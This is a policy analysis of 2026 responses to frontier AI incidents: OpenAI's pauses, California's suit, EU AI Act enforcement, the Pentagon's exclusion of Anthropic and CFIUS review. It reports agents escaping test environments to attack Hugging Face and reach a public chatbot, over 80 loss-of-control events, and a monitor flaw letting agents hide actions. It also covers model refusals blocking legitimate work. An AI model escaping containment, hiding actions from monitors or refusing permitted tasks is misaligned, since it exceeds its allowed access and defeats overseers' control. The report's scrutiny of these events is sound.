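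The state has already obtained information that Congress did not get. IBTimes UK reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's staff that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents are confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his objection to some extent, but OpenAI had the largest known intrusion and the longest record of missed warnings.

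### OpenAI's two pauses

In its initial emergency response, OpenAI stopped the hacking test, shut down the research model and closely related models, and locked away their weights. By 25 July it had ended all training of the research model. It also halted any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let them restart one by one under tighter controls.

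On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the July intrusion and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

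Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping completely. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause. That argument is awkward because Anthropic's models had entered outsiders' systems during tests, even if those intrusions were smaller.

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no live internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the review began.

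OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It abandoned training of the model involved. It restarted work on the others on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October.

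While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an ideal it was working towards and did not say who should impose the requirement.

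OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out the rules that resulted from these events. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out, so that it can find gaps before other agents do. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

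Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a new central system can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. In September, most of the delay came before that decision, while people worked out what to do. The system will therefore help most when monitoring software triggers it directly, which its design allows. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

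### Who decides when a pause ends

After the Cruise crash, California's DMV decided whether the company's driverless cars could return, and the cars never did. OpenAI, however, set the conditions for ending its September pause and decided itself that it had met them. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) makes this point about the restart and adds that OpenAI admits future models may find other gaps. No federal order would have prevented OpenAI from resuming after two days.

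The person who decides when to end a company's pause works for an organisation that loses money and ground to competitors while the pause lasts. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the danger, since the repairs kept the agents off the internet for only a day. An outside inspector would have had less reason to hurry, and could have insisted on an explanation of what the agents had been doing before allowing the tests to resume. Even so, an inspector might not have done better, because OpenAI's own incident managers did not understand the agents' behaviour.

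Outside checks on the later repairs were incomplete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

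OpenAI's pauses stopped training, where the danger had arisen, while the June order restricted only who could use two finished models. OpenAI could also act within hours and adjust each restriction to a particular kind of research, which would have been very difficult for a regulator without engineers inside the company.

State control does not guarantee a careful check either. Malaysia accepted X's assurance that it had fixed Grok, and the Commerce Department published no tests when it lifted its order on Anthropic. The main advantage of a state order is that the company cannot end it alone. How much safety this adds depends on whether officials have the staff and evidence to refuse to lift the order.

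### Why a jailbreak brought an order and an intrusion did not

The difference from the government's response in June seems surprising at first, because nobody had shown that the jailbreak Amazon found led to any harm, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. No official has publicly explained the difference, so the reasons have to be inferred from what the government did and said.

Legal power explains much of the difference between the two cases. Export law let the Commerce Department restrict Fable 5 because foreigners were using it, or at least gave the department an argument for doing so. OpenAI was testing its research model privately and had no foreign customers for it. The department could have required a licence before OpenAI's foreign staff worked with the model's technology, but American staff could have carried on testing. The sponsors of the shutdown bill called export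 law an awkward instrument for the purpose, according to the newsletter aicentral, in *Thinking Outside the Box*.

The federal government had some legal tools. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that resembles the law California used, and its chairman helps lead the new task force. But the government had no power to halt a laboratory's tests overnight. This better explains why it issued no emergency order in July than why it went four months without bringing a case.

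A second explanation is that there was little left to switch off. The research model had no users, and OpenAI had stopped the test, without being told to, before the public knew whose agents were responsible. This fits the account from the government's side in June that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access. OpenAI never refused a request to stop, so nobody knows how the government would have responded to a refusal.

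This explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because the public was already using it when it took part in the intrusion. The government had limited the model to approved partners for the first 12 days after its launch, so officials knew how to restrict it, if only by asking. They may have seen less need to restrict it again because the public version had safeguards that the test version lacked. In its own measurements after the intrusion, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

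Rivalry with China probably mattered too, though the evidence is indirect. At the accord's signing Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That belief would give him a reason not to halt American research. It could also justify keeping an American model away from foreigners, and the June letter cited military intelligence users in China. But Trump made the remark two months after the intrusion and was not explaining why he had left OpenAI alone.

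The political explanation is that the administration disliked Anthropic and was easier on its competitor. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this plausible, and the timing of the June order did not weaken the suspicion. But when Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered other organisations' systems, the administration issued no public order either. If hostility were the main reason for the June order, those disclosures would have been a much better excuse for an order than Amazon's jailbreak was. Officials may also have become more cautious after allies, customers and security experts criticised the June order, but no public evidence shows that the criticism influenced them.

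## The European Union's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

American officials had no law written for an AI model that escapes from a laboratory test, but the European Union (EU) has the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks). Among the cases here, it is the only standing law that expressly lets an authority withdraw such a model from the market. However, legislators wrote it mainly for models on sale, and lawyers doubt that it covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped in the summer of 2026. By 6 December, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked both companies for information but had restricted neither.

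The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained these powers.

The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the large-scale harms these providers must address.

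### From a question to a withdrawal

Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask for the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The next step is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to examine the model itself. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an examination if the company's answers were insufficient to assess compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 outside experts.

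*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the European Commission to demand a company's source code, its model weights and every level of access that its own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can appoint outside experts, but must take into account any contracts they had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. That could complicate the choice of Apollo Research or METR, which signed agreements with OpenAI in November.

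The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These measures are more drastic, yet the text doesn't require such a concern for them, only that they be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

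A company risks a fine if it refuses one of the "requests" described in the article. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or fails to carry out a measure. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and this period restarts whenever it takes an investigative step, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

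These steps would be slow in an emergency, so the procedural regulation adds a faster one. The Commission may order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. This power took effect on 10 August 2026 and is the nearest European equivalent to the Commerce Department's overnight letter to Anthropic. A company might challenge it in court because interim measures do not appear in Articles 91 to 93, and the Commission introduced them in a regulation about procedure.

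### The questions to the two companies

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion on record with "silence", Soares reported. The Commission did not yet have the power to compel answers.

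The EU began using its new powers soon afterwards. By early September it had sent questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to selected developers, which it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about the loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was security, including whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen also mentioned outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

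She did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. According to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, on the French technology site KultureGeek, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek says that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24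 November. The Commission has confirmed that it has the replies, but not when they arrived.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), that was still its public position on 6 December, and it had announced no decision. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine but would not by itself restrict any model. The Commission can also demand access or request measures without opening proceedings.

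The AI Office has to check two companies' accounts of what their agents did, and it has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

### Whether the Act covers a laboratory test

The Act has a broad exemption for research. Article 2(8) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) also excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before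 they reach the market.

A Commission official has said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable, despite the exemption, if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that the official gave the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. Some legal experts object that the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing.

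The objection is serious. The official's test is where the effects occur, but the exemption depends on whether a company has put its model on the market. That means supplying it to others as part of its business, which OpenAI was hardly doing when its agents broke into someone else's servers. Hugging Face is also an American company, so the Commission would have to show what effects the intrusion had in Europe, which may be why it asked about affected EU organisations.

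The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase probably refers to planned trials outside a laboratory. Both companies had meant their agents to stay in isolated or simulated environments, although the agents did attack real servers. Reading the phrase to include accidental escapes would help the Commission, but it would make a rule about how companies choose to test apply to accidents as well.

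Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that a model still in the laboratory does not meet the Act's definition, so Article 55 does not cover it. On that reading, "development" would refer to making a model that later goes on sale.

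This reply is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the intrusion after OpenAI had released it. The exemption for testing ends when a model reaches the market. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 in Europe, the Commission could argue that Article 55 covered further tests of it, without relying on the official's theory about escapes. OpenAI could answer that the unreleased research model did most of the damage. It could also answer that the test version of GPT-5.6 was not the product it sold, because it had removed the filters. The first answer is probably stronger, because switching off a filter does not obviously create a new model. The same reasoning would apply to Anthropic if the Claude models in its incidents were already on sale.

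It is also unclear when the Act covers models used only inside a company. A company can bring a model under the Act by building it into its own system and putting that system into service, even if it never sells the model separately. Purely internal processes are an exception, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. A developer might therefore have to follow the rules if its European staff used a powerful unreleased model for everyday work, but probably not if it kept the model in California and used it only for research.

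OpenAI could also object that the Hugging Face intrusion happened before the Commission could impose fines. That objection looks weaker, because the duties were already in force and the procedural regulation has no exception for conduct before August 2026. The agent that got round OpenAI's internet restrictions did so on 20 September, after the Commission's power to impose fines had begun, but the research exemption would again be an obstacle in that case.

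### What an order could do about an unreleased model

If the Commission wanted to prevent another escape by a research model that OpenAI keeps in California, a withdrawal or recall would achieve nothing, because no European customer has the model. An interim measure could stop OpenAI from releasing it in the EU, but that would help only if OpenAI intended to release it. Like other release bans, the measure would still allow OpenAI to develop and use the model in-house and to sell any successor outside the EU.

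An order to reduce the risk would be more useful. The Commission might require OpenAI to run hacking tests without live internet access and to monitor every run, both of which would address what went wrong in July. But it would first have to complete an evaluation, and OpenAI would argue that the Commission may not evaluate a model outside the Act's definition. The Commission could avoid part of this problem by evaluating a released model such as GPT-5.6 and ordering changes to how OpenAI tests it. OpenAI probably wouldn't maintain a worse containment system for research models than for released ones, so the order might reduce the risk from both.

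The Commission cannot shut down servers in California, so it would have to rely on fines and on OpenAI's wish to keep selling in Europe. This pressure could be considerable, since X made commitments to Indonesia and Malaysia for access to much smaller markets. The Commission would find it harder to carry out a threat to have the company's existing models withdrawn, because European users would lose them, as they lost Fable 5 in June.

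A negotiated outcome looks more promising. Under Article 93, a provider can offer measures to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make the offer binding and end its action. OpenAI has already adopted many of the obvious measures, but it can now drop them whenever it likes. If the Commission made them binding, OpenAI would need the Commission's permission to abandon them, and the Commission could reopen closed proceedings over a breach. The arrangement would resemble Cruise's federal consent order, but would cover how OpenAI contains its systems as well as how it reports on them. Its terms would need regular revision, because OpenAI's own precautions changed so much between July and November.

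### The risk of a trade dispute

Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States. President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

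Researchers and civil-society groups have urged the Commission not to be deterred. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a letter to the Commission's leaders, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She also wanted the AI Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible advice for a small regulator, but several of those companies are American, so the US government will see even an impartial inquiry as a campaign against American business. The Commission can partly answer that charge by pointing to California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, which accuses OpenAI of much the same failure.

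## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026, the US Defence Department barred Anthropic from its contracts because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth did this by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Two courts have since ruled on the scope of this power. No accident prompted the restriction, which came three months before the export order that took two of the company's models offline.

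### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defence Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

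In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

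The department objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei's concerns by telling him that they were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

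Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing that Anthropic be designated a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes. Anthropic received notice the next day but did not get the determination until 19 March, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). It had already sued by then. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the department's risk assessment, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

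### The two statutes

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried about attacks on military networks through a global supply chain. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table compares them using the official text of § 4713 in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* and the California court's account of § 3252.

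| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Effect on the system or product | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" it | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" it |
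| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Information technology in general, including cloud services |
| Who can use the power | The Defence Secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to reply, which an agency can postpone if the matter is urgent |
| Alternatives | The secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The agency head must make the same finding |
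| Later checks | None comparable | Annual review; the power expires at the end of 2033 |

Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a company from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. Section 4713 lets an agency reject a supplier in a much wider range of technology purchases and direct its contractors not to use that supplier as a subcontractor. Neither law lets the Pentagon stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its private business. Hegseth's post claimed to do that, and government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for it.

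### The California ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March, apart from the § 4713 exclusion, which was not before her. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, however stubbornly.

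The government based its case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it.

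Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of its model. That is possible in principle, but they conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left their distrust of the company as the only difference between it and its competitors.

Lin also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measures were available, but had not discussed any. The department's rules called for its under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, the chief negotiator, had provided it instead.

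Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. Michael's memo was direct evidence of this, because it listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She also found that the government had violated the company's right to due process, since Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding about how its models work if anyone had asked beforehand. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

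### The appeal ruling for the Pentagon

Challenges under § 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion.

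The decision depended largely on the word "manipulate", which Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. He read "deny" as declining to grant or allow. These definitions appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

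With those meanings, ordinary safety training falls under the statute. A developer trains a model to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how the model operates. When the model refuses a request, it denies the user a function. The majority held that whether the law applies depends on Anthropic's actions, regardless of its motives.

Katsas cited Claude's refusal to perform some tasks for government users. The California record describes one such episode in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and some of its requests failed. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in that record suggests the agency was dissatisfied. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system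 might "fail to engage", as quoted by MeriTalk.

The overseas operation looks less alarming in Lin's account. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it while talking to another supplier, but the company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection. Still, § 4713 concerns risk, so the department did not have to show that Claude had ever failed in combat.

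The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure would work. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the majority credited his preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. It also reasoned that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much.

On due process, the court held that Anthropic could respond after the decision because the government had needed to act quickly. The judges noted that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic did respond, and the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). A reply is worth less after a decision than before it, particularly when the secretary has already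 publicly called his decision final.

The majority dismissed the free speech claim because it saw no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The department had tolerated that advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. In the majority's view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term he considered essential.

### The dissent and the conflict between the courts

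Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it. Because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would limit it to deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. A strong point in favour of her reading is that the references to sabotage and malice add almost nothing if "manipulate" covers any control over a product. The majority can answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and in 2018 replaced "adversary" with "any person".

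Henderson was also concerned that, under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She did not believe Congress had meant to give a secretary that leverage over an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

The different wording of the two statutes can explain why Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington on the definition of a supply-chain risk. The D.C. Circuit said that the California court had reasonably found no hostile motive. But the wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, because both considered the same events. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, since he demanded a contract term rather than silence. Michael's memo supports the California court, and his complaints in it about the press are hard to reconcile with a finding of no causal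 connection at all.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also challenged the lack of notice and the rulings on due process and speech. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, telling the full court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

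### What the exclusion covers in practice

On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. The deadline fell around 1 September, and it is unclear whether they met it. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defence Department, started using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, within the 180-day period.

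A standard clause in federal contracts forbids contractors to supply or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". They may have to find and report any use of Claude in their government work, including inside other companies' software, and stop using it if the department tells them to. Many have also been asked to certify that they do not use Claude.

The exclusion clearly covers an engineer who uses Claude to write code for a Pentagon weapons contract. It is much less clear whether a contractor can keep an accounting system that runs on Claude and supports both its military and civilian work. The National Law Review's analysts expect some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. If many do, the exclusion will have part of the effect of the wider boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

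Most other uses remain lawful. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the president's order to civilian agencies, so they can still buy Claude. Defence contractors can use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon, and private customers face no restriction. A second National Law Review article describes the position after both rulings similarly and advises contractors to treat the § 4713 exclusion as an active requirement.

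The financial damage is hard to measure because Lin's first injunction came within a month. Before then, one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. However, the broadest measures were not in force for most of that time.

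### Consequences for companies that restrict their own models

The Pentagon has good reasons not to depend on a model whose developer reserves the right to limit its use. A commander needs to know in advance that a system will work. Tests cannot cover every situation in a war, and a model trained to refuse some military tasks might also refuse permitted tasks that resemble them. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If his account is accurate, Anthropic set a condition that no military could accept during an attack.

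The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues on grounds of democratic control that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without any intent to sabotage. This is a serious objection to Henderson's reading, under which § 4713 would not cover such a risk.

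These reasons justify buying from someone else, but they are less convincing as grounds for a security designation, because the department had worked under the same two limits for about two years and Anthropic had offered to leave in an orderly way. The best argument for the designation is that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would have left Claude in other suppliers' products. Lin noted that Michael did not mention this problem in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with subcontractors.

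The appeal ruling affects more companies than Anthropic. Developers of frontier models routinely train them to refuse some requests, which is enough to count as manipulation under the majority's reading. Officials must still find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable. But the court deferred heavily to Hegseth on these points, so in practice a developer's risk of exclusion depends mostly on whether the department dislikes its restrictions. Lawyers have suggested that the same reasoning could apply to a cloud provider that cuts off customers who do not pay. Nobody has tried to apply it that way, and a court might be less deferential without a war in progress.

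A developer has no obviously safe way to keep its limits and still sell to the Pentagon. Writing them only into the contract may not help. According to the California record, Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual and it had no technical means of enforcing them on deployed models, yet the D.C. Circuit held that the company was willing and able to enforce its restrictions through training. A company could sell the military a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic already did to some extent, or give up military work. The ruling does not allow the government to change a model's training or stop its sale to the public.

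Developers may also face conflicting demands. In June the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic because it considered the safeguards on a public model too weak, while the Pentagon was excluding the company over restrictions it considered too strict. The two departments were concerned with different users, so a developer could in principle satisfy both by maintaining separate models. That would be harder after an incident, when the natural response is to add refusals quickly and accept that some will block legitimate work.

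Excluding a company from government contracts would be a fast but narrow response to an AI accident. Under the urgent procedure in § 4713, an agency can exclude a company before hearing its response and without proving bad intent. If the government had used this procedure against OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, federal agencies would have lost access to OpenAI's products, but the company could have continued the tests from which its agents escaped.

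## National security review of who owns an AI company

A review of ownership can give officials a say in a company's management, whereas the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic ended a contract without giving them one. When a foreign investor buys into an American business, the government can approve the deal on conditions that last for years, such as the appointment of directors it has vetted and monitors who report to it. These conditions are a detailed model for supervising a technology company after an accident, though the long dispute over TikTok shows how hard they are to verify when the product is software.

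### The American committee and its conditions

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which also includes six other departments and two White House offices. The committee can review deals that give a foreigner control of an American business, as well as smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Most companies notify it voluntarily, but some are required to. It can also review unreported deals, even after they close.

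The committee has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025. If it cannot resolve its concerns, it may refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell a business it has already bought, and he must announce the decision publicly. The committee keeps nearly everything else confidential, including whether a company has filed. The process can take much longer than 105 days, because companies that need more time to negotiate withdraw their notice and file again.

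Between approval and prohibition lies the mitigation agreement, a contract in which the companies accept security conditions so that the deal can go ahead. Typical terms include:

- a security officer, director or board observer whom the government has approved;
- limits on who may enter certain sites or use certain technology, and separate computer networks;
- limits on what the foreign owner may learn from the business or discuss with it;
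- annual reports, outside audits, an independent monitor, and inspections by officials.

Companies that break an agreement risk a fine and, more seriously, a new review. Approval normally prevents the government from reopening a deal, but a material breach or a false statement can remove that protection. The government can therefore threaten the owner with losing the business long after the sale.

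Officials attach such conditions to few deals. In 2025 the committee accepted 207 full notices and cleared 15 of them, about 7%, with mitigation agreements. The share was about 15% in 2023, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026). Companies abandoned seven more deals in 2025 because the committee found no adequate conditions or proposed ones they would not accept. The president issued orders on two deals. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns against reading the lower rate as leniency, since some risks may be too fundamental for an agreement to address or too difficult to monitor. The Trump administration also wants to stop using open-ended agreements for investors from adversary countries, but Dechert notes that the decline began before it took office.

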